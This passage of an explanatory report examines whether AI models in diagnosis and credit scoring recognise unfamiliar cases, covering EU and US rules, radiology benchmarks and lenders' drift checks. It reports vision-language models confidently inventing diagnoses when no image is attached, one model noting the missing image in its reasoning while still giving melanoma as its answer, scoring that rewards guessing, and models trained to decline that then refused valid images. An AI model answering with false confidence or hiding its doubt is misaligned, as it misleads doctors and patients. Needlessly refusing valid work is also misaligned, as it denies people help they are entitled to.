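Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including credit applicants, the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent, but the company must then usually let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

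In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This makes it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The Court reasoned that the law could otherwise leave applicants unprotected, because the lender would formally make the decision but only the bureau would know how the score worked.

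In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used their data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome may be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

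This helps an applicant find errors in their file, but it may not reveal that the model was extrapolating. The lender in the earlier example could correctly tell the applicant with 300 months of credit history that 290 months would have given the same result. Both histories lie far outside the data, so the explanation would not show whether either prediction was reliable.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) goes further than the GDPR on human review. It requires member states to apply it from November 20, 2026, and covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review of the decision. Unlike the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, these apply even if the decision was only partly automated.

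The applicant has to request a review, so the directive doesn't require the lender to identify unfamiliar cases. Applicants who don't know that the model had little information about them may see no reason to request one.

The directive also allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. This protects people from loans they can't afford, but it would probably also rule out random lending like Monedo's in Spain, at least to applicants the lender expects to default.

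### General-purpose chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot can comment on a photograph of a mole or on a loan application, but rules that depend on a product's stated purpose are hard to apply to it. If a company advertised its chatbot for checking moles, the FDA would probably treat it as a medical device. As of March 2026, the FDA had not authorized any phone or web app that gives the public diagnostic information about skin lesions. A company that offers its chatbot for general use and makes no medical claims probably needs no clearance, even if many people use the chatbot to check their moles.

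According to Covington, the FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support covers only tools for healthcare professionals and does not address those for patients. CITI Program, a training provider, says decision support for patients and caregivers generally falls under the device rules, but a chatbot's maker can still argue that it never intended the chatbot to provide such support.

Chatbots also fall outside much of the professional and banking guidance. The Royal College of Radiologists leaves large language models out of its monitoring guidance, though it wants staff training to cover them. The American banking agencies exclude generative AI and AI agents from theirs because they consider the technology new and fast-changing. They expect banks to rely on their own risk management, and in April 2026 they said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. A bank that used a chatbot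 to assess applicants would therefore have less specific guidance than one using logistic regression, but it would still have to give each refused applicant specific reasons.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the developers of general-purpose models. A hospital or lender that repurposes a chatbot for a high-risk use, such as scoring applicants, can become its "provider" under Article 25 and take on a maker's duties, including responsibility for the system's limits. These duties start only when the rules for high-risk systems take effect.

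### The requirements by sector

| Sector | Must the model abstain? | Must anyone state its limits? | Must a person review the case? | Must anyone explain the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin devices for trained doctors, US | No | Yes, the maker | Yes, the doctor makes the diagnosis | The label must help doctors interpret the output |
| Radiology triage, US | No | Yes, the maker | Yes, every scan stays in the queue | No, but the label must describe when the software may fail |
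| Medical devices, EU | No, but fail-safe plans are an option under the AI Act | Yes, the maker | Depends on the intended use; the AI Act requires oversight of the system from August 2028 | Doctors must be able to interpret the output from August 2028 |
| Bank lending, US | No | Recommended for banks, not binding | No | Yes, with specific reasons for a refusal |
| Consumer lending, EU | No, but fail-safe plans are an option under the AI Act | Yes, the maker, from December 2027 | Usually, if the applicant asks | Yes, if the applicant asks |

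## Whether image-reading models show doubt on unfamiliar cases

No regulator requires a diagnostic model to abstain on an unfamiliar case, so a patient's safety can depend on whether the model becomes less confident on such cases. Researchers have tested this mainly in laboratories. They give models images of diseases the models weren't trained on, altered images, the wrong image or no image, and check whether the models still answer.

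### Skin diseases absent from training

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which runs public contests in classifying skin lesions, included unfamiliar cases in its 2019 test. Entrants trained their models on 25,331 dermoscope images in eight categories. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belonged to a ninth category, "unknown", absent from the training data.

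*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, 2022) reports that the 25 best algorithms classified as malignant 47.1% of the images from categories they had not been trained on. In a clinic, this would have led to many unnecessary biopsies. Entrants had some warning, because one team's paper, *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, lists the unknown category among the problems to solve.

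A model's false alarm at least sends the patient to a doctor, so calling an unfamiliar cancer harmless is the more dangerous mistake. esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition* describes a test of two models on rare cancers. The first sorted lesions by risk and rated 50 of 63 Merkel cell carcinomas and unpigmented melanomas as high risk. But it gave the same rating to 62% of the growths of two harmless kinds, so its warnings are weak evidence that it recognized anything unusual about the cancers.

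The second model listed its five most likely diagnoses for each image. Merkel cell carcinoma was not among them for any of the 28 images of that disease, possibly because the training data contained no examples of it. All 140 suggestions were therefore wrong, and the model should have given none.

In *Out-of-Distribution Performance Analysis of Skin Lesion Classifiers for dermoscopic images*, researchers trained four older types of network on public images and tested them on private collections. The best had an area under the curve of 0.895 on familiar data. Its performance held up fairly well on the private collections overall, but dropped markedly where patients' ages and diagnoses differed most from the training data. A clinic could cope with such drops if the model's confidence also fell in those cases.

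### Confidence based on the wrong features

A model's confidence may not fall on unfamiliar cases if it relies on something other than signs of the disease. In 2018 Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the hospitals, so a model trained on X-rays from several hospitals could predict pneumonia partly by identifying the hospital. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues found that models for detecting COVID-19 relied on similar shortcuts, such as text markers on the X-ray, and were less accurate at new hospitals.

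A film that shows an unfamiliar disease can still carry a familiar marker. The model may then give a confident answer because the feature it relies on looks familiar.

Testing a model at one new hospital may not reveal such weaknesses. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reports on 16Bit's software, which estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. The software was about as accurate on 1,202 images from an outside collection as on 1,425 from the contest for which 16Bit had developed it. Researchers at the University of Maryland then altered the images to imitate variations in clinical practice.

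Turning the hand X-rays upside down raised the software's average error in estimating bone age from 6.9 to 45.2 months. The software should have rejected these images or turned them the right way up, but it gave a bone age as usual. Changes in brightness, contrast and resolution also increased the error significantly. Samantha Santomartino, who presented the study, accepted that some of the alterations were extreme but said that rotated images are not uncommon in practice.

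### Diagnoses without an image

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can produce a diagnosis even when there is no image. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them to models without the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, when they should have pointed out that the image was missing. When the prompt included extra instructions of the kind common in model testing, most described such details 90–100% of the time.

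Asadi and colleagues call these answers mirages. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from five types of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. The model sometimes answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall it named a disease more often. The diseases included melanoma and heart attack, which would call for urgent action.

Four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six widely used tests of image understanding without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. High accuracy on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model would notice an unfamiliar image, because the model may hardly be using the image.

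To make the tests fairer, Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. On a set of microscopy questions, this lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The drop exaggerates the problem, because the method also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck, while keeping those where the guesses were wrong.

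Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Training minimizes a loss, and the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it. The difference is

loss without the image − loss with the image = I(A; V | Q)

where I(A; V | Q) is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" in 95% of the training cases. A model that ignores the image and always gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0 for a model that reads every image perfectly. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the loss without the image would be 0.69. Predictable questions therefore give the model little reason to use the image. Ordinary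 training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalizes a confident answer about one.

Later models differ a lot in how often they invent a diagnosis. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, sent 11,700 requests about a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without attaching an image. Most requests gave the patient's age, sex and race. GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis at least some of the time for each of the 36 combinations of image type and patient. Claude did so for only six, and Gemini never gave a diagnosis more than about 6% of the time.

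Claude's worst result was for a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole". It answered melanoma in 94 of 100 responses, although it had always declined when the request did not describe the patient. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. A hospital that tested only one wording could have concluded that the model was very unsafe or perfectly safe, depending on which one it used.

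In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still named the disease in the separate diagnosis field. A doctor who read the whole response would see the doubt, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would omit it. Vohra's requests included a false statement that one image was attached, so the rates may not match those in ordinary use.

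A model's internal activations may indicate that an image is missing even when its answer doesn't. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found that mirages have a recognizable pattern in these activations. A hospital can catch a missing file without looking inside the model, by having an ordinary program count the attachments before sending the request. A scan of the wrong patient or body part is harder to catch that way.

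### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India uses the Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) benchmark to test whether a model can recognize when a real but difficult scan is beyond its competence.

The first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), released in September 2025, had 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web interface. It averaged 57% over three runs with a setting that allowed more reasoning.

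RadLE 2.0 followed in July 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring. A model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model scored 758.

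The maximum works out at 10 points per case. If a model has a probability p of being right and answers with full confidence, its expected score is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is above zero when p is above 0.5, so a model should decline when it is more likely to be wrong than right. The rule matches Chow's rule with a referral penalty of 0.5, which is lenient for medicine. If a hospital considered a wrong diagnosis nine times as bad as a right one is good, it would want the model to decline unless p was above 0.9.

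If lower confidence ratings also gain as many points for a right answer as they lose for a wrong one, a model maximizes its expected score by using only the highest rating and "I don't know". The score would then measure whether the model chooses the right cases to answer, but would not reward it for distinguishing a 60% chance of being right from a 95% chance.

Different models led on different measures, which three invented models can illustrate. All of them answer with full confidence or not at all:

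| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy on all 200 | Score | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 | 45% |
| B | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50% | 600 | 29% |
| C | 63 | 7 | 130 | 31.5% | 560 | 10% |

Model A has the best accuracy because it guesses on every case, and accuracy doesn't penalize guessing. Model B has the best score. Model C makes the fewest errors per answer but leaves 130 cases to radiologists.

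In RadLE 2.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on a "handover" index, which combines how reliable a model's answers are, how many cases it answers and how well it hands over uncertain ones. A hospital's choice of model would therefore depend on whether a radiologist checks every answer.

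According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more cases. Models that anyone can download and models trained specifically for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

These results are good evidence that many models answer too often on hard cases, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. The companies keep most of their training data secret, so nobody can tell which of the 200 cases were outside the range of a given model's training data.

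### Stated confidence on brain MRI

RadLE gives each model one overall score. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hospital could find any confidence threshold at which a model's answers would be safe to accept. The study used eight vision-language models that anyone can download. Each model viewed single brain MRI slices, answered whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

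Of the 3,888 slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and experts' outlines of the tumour or treatment-related changes determined the right answer. The other 2,682 came from healthy volunteers, and the study counted every "yes" on these as wrong. A confidence threshold would be useful only if a model stated higher confidence on the slices it judged correctly than on those it misjudged.

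On the glioma patients, no threshold selected any set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less, for any model. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues searched the thresholds after seeing the right answers, an advantage no hospital would have, so this is strong negative evidence. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% of the slices, and no other model kept more than 2.5%. The table gives the coverage for four of the models, along with a simple rule that accepts every "yes" and ignores confidence:

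| Model | Lesions found | Threshold, 10% errors | Threshold, 20% errors | Every "yes", 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 61.6% | 24.4% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.0% | 0 | 57.8% | 0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 63.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 0 | 0 | 35.2% |

MedGemma-4B, which Google adapted for medicine, missed more than half of the lesions, yet its stated confidence averaged 95%. Qwen3.6-27B's "yes" answers, taken together, were wrong just over 20% of the time, so the simple rule of accepting every "yes" narrowly failed and the threshold helped.

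To find out why confidence was such a poor guide, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separated two ways it could be related to correctness. A model may assign higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, which is what a hospital needs. Or it may just assign higher confidence to "yes" than to "no", in a population where "yes" is right more often.

Let c be the stated confidence, and let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of "yes" answers is q, and the average confidence is μ₁ for "yes" and μ₀ for "no". PPV is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and NPV is the same for "no". Then the covariance of confidence and correctness is

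Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + q · Cov(c, z | yes) + (1 − q) · Cov(c, z | no)

The first term comes from differences between "yes" and "no" answers. Of the other two, one is positive when the model is more confident in its right "yes" answers than in its wrong ones, and the other is positive when the same is true of its "no" answers.

Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was about 0.97 for "yes" and 0.905 for "no". On the glioma patients, 52% of its answers were "yes". About 83% of those were right, compared with 44% of its "no" answers, so the first term is roughly

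0.52 × 0.48 × 0.065 × (0.83 − 0.44) = +0.006

On the healthy volunteers, 47.5% of its answers were "yes". All of those were wrong and every "no" was right, so the first term becomes

0.475 × 0.525 × 0.065 × (0 − 1) = −0.016

The other terms are zero for the volunteers, because answers of the same kind are either all right or all wrong. The model's tendency to give a confident "yes" therefore makes confidence look informative in one group and misleading in the other. The correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the two groups for all eight models, although it was close to zero for some.

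Gemma's average confidence was almost identical for right and wrong "yes" answers, at 0.969 and 0.970. However, its 24.4% coverage at a 10% error rate suggests that it had a small group of more reliable answers that these averages don't show.

Developers often respond to overconfidence by recalibrating a model, so that answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. This can make the stated confidence more accurate, but it can't improve a threshold if the answers stay ranked in the same order by confidence. If recalibration changes every 95% to 70% and every 90% to 60%, a threshold between 60% and 70% accepts the same slices, with the same errors, as one between 90% and 95% did before. Recalibrating "yes" and "no" answers separately could change the order, but it would still not help separate right from wrong answers of the same kind.

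A threshold can also become unsafe when a hospital's patients change. If only 10% of slices contained a lesion, rather than the 70% in the glioma group, 81% of Gemma's "yes" answers would be wrong. Testing only on healthy people would also be misleading. InternVL2.5-8B had an error rate below 5% on the volunteers without deferring anything, but it missed most of the lesions in patients.

Confidence also did not fall much for small lesions, which the models missed most often. Qwen3.6-27B found the largest lesions at nearly twice the rate of the smallest, but its average confidence was 96% for the largest and 95% for the smallest.

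Some of the errors may have been scored unfairly, because the experts who outlined the lesions used several types of scan, and a lesion may not be visible on the single slice the model saw. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues partly addressed this by testing four models on large lesions and on negative slices far from any outlined area. No threshold reached 5% in this test either, but GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage at 20% rose from 2.5% to 56%.

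The experiment used fairly small models in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how the strongest commercial models would perform. It also tested only the confidence that models state in words or numbers. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite other research in which internal signals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, supported safer automation. They recommend testing those signals in the same way.

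### Rewarding "I don't know"

One reply to these results is that developers have been rewarding the wrong behavior. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know". Developers who compete on these tests will tend to produce models that guess.

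Vempala (2025), a co-author, proposes in a talk on the paper that a right answer should earn +1, an expression of uncertainty 0, and an error a negative score. If an error costs λ points, answering pays on average when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% when λ = 1, as for full-confidence answers in RadLE 2.0, and 95% when λ = 19. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main existing tests, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

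Vempala describes this work as "entirely theoretical", but there is some evidence that models can learn to decline to answer. The Decoder reports that the hallucination rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 nearly halved because the model refuses to answer more often. The model later led RadLE's handover index. More capable models do not necessarily improve in this way. Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but hallucinates significantly more.

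Ahmed and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained models on 3,000 questions, each paired with four inputs: the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same general kind, and an unrelated image. The models learned to answer when given the right image and decline when given any of the others. The test covered 1,000 new questions on ten kinds of material, from chest X-rays to documents.

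Before this training, the models answered as if they had the right image in 45–88% of the cases where they should have declined. Afterwards, they did so in 3–18%, across 15 training runs with ten models. Mirages on black images disappeared. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same general type as the right one, just as an unfamiliar disease on a chest scan is harder for detectors to flag than an image of an abdomen. These cases were also hard for humans to judge, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of the 140 they checked.

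The training made some models too cautious. In four runs with the same model that differed only in their random starting points, it refused to answer for between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. A hospital would therefore have to measure the refusal rate for the exact version it installs.

To improve, the models needed training examples that paired questions with missing or wrong images. Teaching them to refuse in general did not produce the improvement. Outlier exposure has the same requirement, and the same limit applies here, because the test images were new but were wrong in ways the models had trained on. It remains unclear whether such a model would decline to answer when given the right kind of scan showing a disease it had never learned.

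A better scoring rule doesn't solve that problem either. It makes declining worthwhile when p is low, but the model still has to estimate p, and it may overestimate p when an unfamiliar disease closely resembles a common one.

### What would settle the question

A decisive test would need diseases the model is known not to have learned. Researchers could remove several diseases from a model's training data, set its confidence threshold using patients with the remaining diseases, and count how many cases of the removed diseases it still answers. They should report these results separately from those for hard cases of familiar diseases, because a combined error rate could hide a complete failure on the unfamiliar ones. For commercial models with secret training data, researchers could partly substitute for this test by deliberately submitting scans the model was not designed to read.

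The test does not need a huge number of cases. If a model declined to answer on all of 59 randomly chosen unfamiliar cases, researchers could be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than 5% of such cases. The test should also require the model to answer a useful share of familiar cases at the same threshold, since a model that always declines would pass the first part.

A silent trial could then show whether the result holds in ordinary hospital work. Even a trial as large as the British one, which had 63,083 chest films, would include only about six patients with a disease that appears on one film in 10,000, so several hospital groups would have to pool their cases.

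Reports of device incidents can't replace such a trial, because people report only the errors they notice, and a confident wrong answer about an unfamiliar disease can look just like a correct one. The reports also leave out cases in which the model rightly declined, so they can't show how often it fails.

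## Whether lenders notice when applicants or the economy change

A wrong diagnosis can come to light within days, but a lender may not discover a bad loan for a year or more, because borrowers take time to default. Lenders normally never find out that they wrongly refused an applicant.

If a model predicts whether a borrower will default within 12 months, the lender can check its predictions only on loans that are at least a year old. *The Population Accuracy Index* (Taplin and Hunt, 2019) points out that the lender's conclusions about the model are therefore at least a year out of date. Missed first payments give an earlier warning, but some borrowers who miss one catch up, so the lender has to guess how many will default.

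### The population stability index

A lender can compare its current applicants with the people its model was built on without waiting for any outcomes. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which Lewis introduced in 1994. The lender divides the scores into bands, finds the share of applicants in each band, and adds up over all bands:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

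The expected shares come from the population used to develop the model. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so each term is zero or positive, and changes in different bands can't cancel out.

Suppose a lender expected 20% of applicants in its lowest score band, 30% in the middle and 50% in the highest, but now gets 35%, 30% and 35%. The lowest band contributes 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.084, the middle band contributes 0, and the highest band contributes −0.15 × ln(0.35/0.50) = 0.053. The total is 0.137.

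By convention, lenders take no action when the PSI is below 0.10, investigate when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model when it is above 0.25. The lender in the example should therefore investigate.

These levels do not depend on the number of applicants. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues simulated a lender with 50 borrowers in ten bands whose population had not changed. The PSI reached 0.25 in about 24% of the simulations. With 500 borrowers and a true value of 0.10, it almost never reached 0.25. Potgieter and colleagues count this as a failure to detect a moderate shift. That seems a little harsh, since a true value of 0.10 would often set off the lower alarm. They propose that a lender decide how large a shift it can tolerate in any band, such as five percentage points, and then set alarm levels that depend on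 the number of borrowers and bands.

The PSI also does not account for how risky each band is, as Folpmers (2021) notes in *Probability of Default Pros and Cons of the Population Stability Index*. If a lender expected 50% of applicants in the lowest band and 20% in the highest, and now gets 35% in each, the PSI is again 0.137, although the applicants have become safer. In *Investigating Causes of Model Instability*, Taplin cites examples in which the PSI signalled instability although the model's accuracy had improved.

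### The same applicants, more defaults

A more serious weakness is that the formula contains no default rates. Suppose that 10% of borrowers in the lowest band normally default, 4% in the middle and 1% in the highest:

| Situation | Shares (low, middle, high) | Default rates | PSI | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 20%, 30%, 50% | 10%, 4%, 1% | 0 | 3.7% |
| More low-scoring applicants | 35%, 30%, 35% | 10%, 4%, 1% | 0.137 | 5.1% |
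| Same applicants in a recession | 20%, 30%, 50% | 20%, 8%, 2% | 0 | 7.4% |

The recession does more damage than the change in applicants, but the PSI stays at zero. Potgieter and colleagues' alternative would also fail to detect the recession. They show that limiting the shift in each band limits the change in the overall default rate, but only if the default rate within each band stays the same.

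The PSI can also miss a small group of unfamiliar applicants. If 50 of 10,000 applicants have a kind of file absent from the model's training data, and they land in the lowest band instead of the highest, the PSI is about 0.0002. A check on each applicant, such as Chen's comparison of ten networks, might catch them. That check would probably miss the recession, because each applicant's file looks the same as before.

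Some banks have started to combine the two kinds of check. A machine-learning model may use hundreds or thousands of variables, and FinRegLab notes that calculating a PSI for each one can trigger many alerts about variables that hardly affect the score. Banks may therefore give more weight to the most predictive variables. Some also look for unusual combinations, such as a very short credit history with a large mortgage, which separate checks on each variable would miss. Taplin studies an index related to the Mahalanobis distance that can be broken down to show how much each applicant contributes to it. Like the PSI, this index measures changes in applicants' characteristics, so it can't detect applicants with the same characteristics defaulting more often.

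Banks can learn only from repayment whether applicants or the economy have changed. FinRegLab reports that some banks regularly update the tables that convert scores into odds of default, and their credit teams use the updates to decide when to recalibrate the model or move a cutoff. The American guidance SR 26-2 also recommends that banks monitor changes in applicants and the economy.

### Clean files in the pandemic

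During the COVID-19 pandemic, even the repayment records became misleading. The CARES Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2020, generally required lenders that let borrowers postpone payments to keep reporting their accounts as up to date if they had been up to date beforehand. A borrower who had lost their job and postponed six payments could therefore have the same repayment record as one who had paid every month.

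A PSI calculated from these files would not have revealed the problem, since it would have counted both borrowers as equally safe. The outcomes were also misleading, because a skipped payment under such an agreement did not count as missed. A model trained on these outcomes could give some warning signs, such as a high card balance, less weight than they deserve in ordinary times.

FinRegLab cites the pandemic as an event that can make a model's performance deteriorate rapidly, and warns that it left abnormal data for building and testing later models. Banks commonly test a new model on loans from a later period than its training data. This guards well against gradual change, but a model built and tested on loans from before 2020 would have passed without being tested under pandemic conditions.

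### Upstart's 2021 loans

Upstart, an American company founded in 2012, uses machine learning to assess applicants for more than 100 banks and credit unions. Upstart's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the company's models as a more accurate way to measure the true risk of a loan, and states that over 91% of that year's loans were approved without human intervention.

Upstart went public in December 2020, while government stimulus payments were helping many borrowers. In March 2022 David Chiaverini, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, downgraded Upstart's shares. According to S&P Global (2022), he did so because securitizations (bundles of loans sold to investors) from 2021 were deteriorating faster than those from 2018 to 2020. He added that Upstart had yet to operate through a true recession. The faster deterioration is good evidence that the newer loans were worse, but it doesn't show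 how far defaults exceeded the model's predictions, because Upstart might have expected somewhat riskier borrowers.

In a 2022 complaint listed by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, investors alleged that Upstart had not disclosed that its model could not adequately account for factors such as interest rates. That case ended in a voluntary dismissal, but a related one continued in Ohio. Bloomberg's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023) reports that a federal judge rejected some of the claims and let others about the underwriting model proceed. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) states that the court certified a class of investors in March 2025 and that the case was still open in mid-2026. Upstart denies the remaining claims, and no court has ruled on whether the model failed.

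The rating agency KBRA (2026) reports full repayment of notes from two securitizations of the 2021 loans, one in September 2021 (originally $671 million) and one in November 2021 ($522 million). The repayment suggests that the protection built into those deals worked, but it is weak evidence that the model's predictions were right, because notes like these usually have first claim on borrowers' payments and other investors absorb the first losses.

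### Adjusting for the economy

Upstart now says that its models do not predict macroeconomic conditions. In 2023 it introduced a new way of calibrating its models and the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how much the current economy adds to the risk of its loans. Upstart (2024) describes both as part of an "intense focus" on calibration. In June 2026 the index was about 1.50, so borrowers with a 6% risk of default in the baseline economy would have a risk of about 9%.

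The results since then are mixed. Upstart expects its personal loans from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 to return about 10.8% a year on average, in line with its targets. But it expects the loans from five of those 12 quarters to fall short, including the first four. The average leaves out the loans from 2021 and 2022.

Upstart attributes the later recovery to more conservative lending, a more stable economy and better models. All three happened over the same period, so its results can't show how much the macroeconomic adjustments contributed. Upstart ran its newer tools on data going back to 2022 and found that they would have avoided part of the trouble. This is some evidence that the tools work, but Upstart designed them after seeing what went wrong in that period. A better test is how the tools handle a change that nobody knew about when Upstart built them.

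### The summer of 2025

When the Upstart Macro Index rose modestly in July and August 2025, the company's risk models approved fewer applicants and raised interest rates in response. On its earnings call, Upstart (2025) said the share of loan inquiries that led to a loan fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third. Upstart made 428,056 loans in the third quarter, so at the earlier rate the same inquiries would have led to nearly 70,000 more.

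In a press release that day, Upstart (2025) said its platform was "performing exactly as designed". But on the call, the company said that Model 22, its latest underwriting model, had "overreacted" to macroeconomic signals, according to The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026). The company acknowledged knowingly calibrating the model to be more conservative. Paul Gu, then chief technology officer, attributed the model's behavior partly to external volatility and partly to its design and sampling variance. An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* found the explanation confusing and at odds with the overall market.

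Upstart cut its forecast of 2025 fee revenue from about $990 million to $946 million, according to the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), which an investor filed that April. The suit concerns a model that gave too much weight to the economy. Bloomberg's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes the suit as at least the second securities suit over the company's risk algorithms. The first accuses Upstart of overstating how well a model worked when it gave the economy too little weight.

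It is hard to tell whether Model 22 was too cautious, because nobody knows how many of the 70,000 people who didn't get loans would have repaid them. Upstart forecasts that its loans from the third quarter of 2025 will meet their target returns, but that forecast covers only the people who got loans.

Upstart has since found a partial way to learn about people it didn't lend to. According to Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Model 25, released at the end of 2025, also learns from past applicants who took similar loans elsewhere. Upstart reports that accuracy improved more than 100 times as much on loans it had not previously won as on its other loans, but this ratio is hard to interpret because the gain on the other loans may have been tiny. The approach is still promising because it uses real outcomes, while reject inference relies on guesses. However, it leaves out applicants whom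 every lender refused.

### Whether overlays and pricing are enough

Lenders can reply that they don't need a model to abstain when the economy changes, because they can tighten the cutoff, charge more, or add an overlay, which is a rule or adjustment applied on top of the model's output. Suppose a lender accepts a default risk of up to 5%, and a recession raises everyone's risk by half. The lender can keep to its limit by approving only applicants for whom the model predicts a risk of 3.3% or less. Or suppose the lender loses 60% of the loan on each default, and the risk for a group of borrowers rises from 6% to 9%. Expected losses then rise by 1.8% of the amount lent, and the lender can raise its interest rate to cover them.

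This reply is strong when a change affects everyone. If a recession made every prediction doubtful, a model that abstained would halt lending or send every application to the lender's staff, who can't forecast next year's default rate either. Upstart tightened its lending in 2025, but software alone still handled 91% of its loans in the first half of 2026.

But an adjustment works only if it is about the right size and comes in time. Upstart introduced its macroeconomic index in 2023, yet its loans from 2023 and early 2024 are falling short of their targets. Upstart says its model then tightened too much in 2025. Raising prices also has limits. Upstart says higher interest rates reduced demand for its loans in 2022, and the borrowers who leave first may well be the safer ones, who can find cheaper credit elsewhere.

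An adjustment can also be right on average and wrong for most individuals. Suppose a recession doubles the risk for half of a lender's borrowers, from 6% to 12%, and leaves the other half at 6%. Raising every estimate from 6% to 9% gives the correct average, but the lender then undercharges the riskier half and overcharges the rest, and may refuse people whose risk has not changed.

Overlays help even less with an unfamiliar applicant, because they start from the model's estimate. The lender's formula that predicted about two defaults per million applicants with 300 months of credit history would predict about three after a 50% overlay, and the lender would still approve all of them.

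## Whether the person who receives a case decides it better

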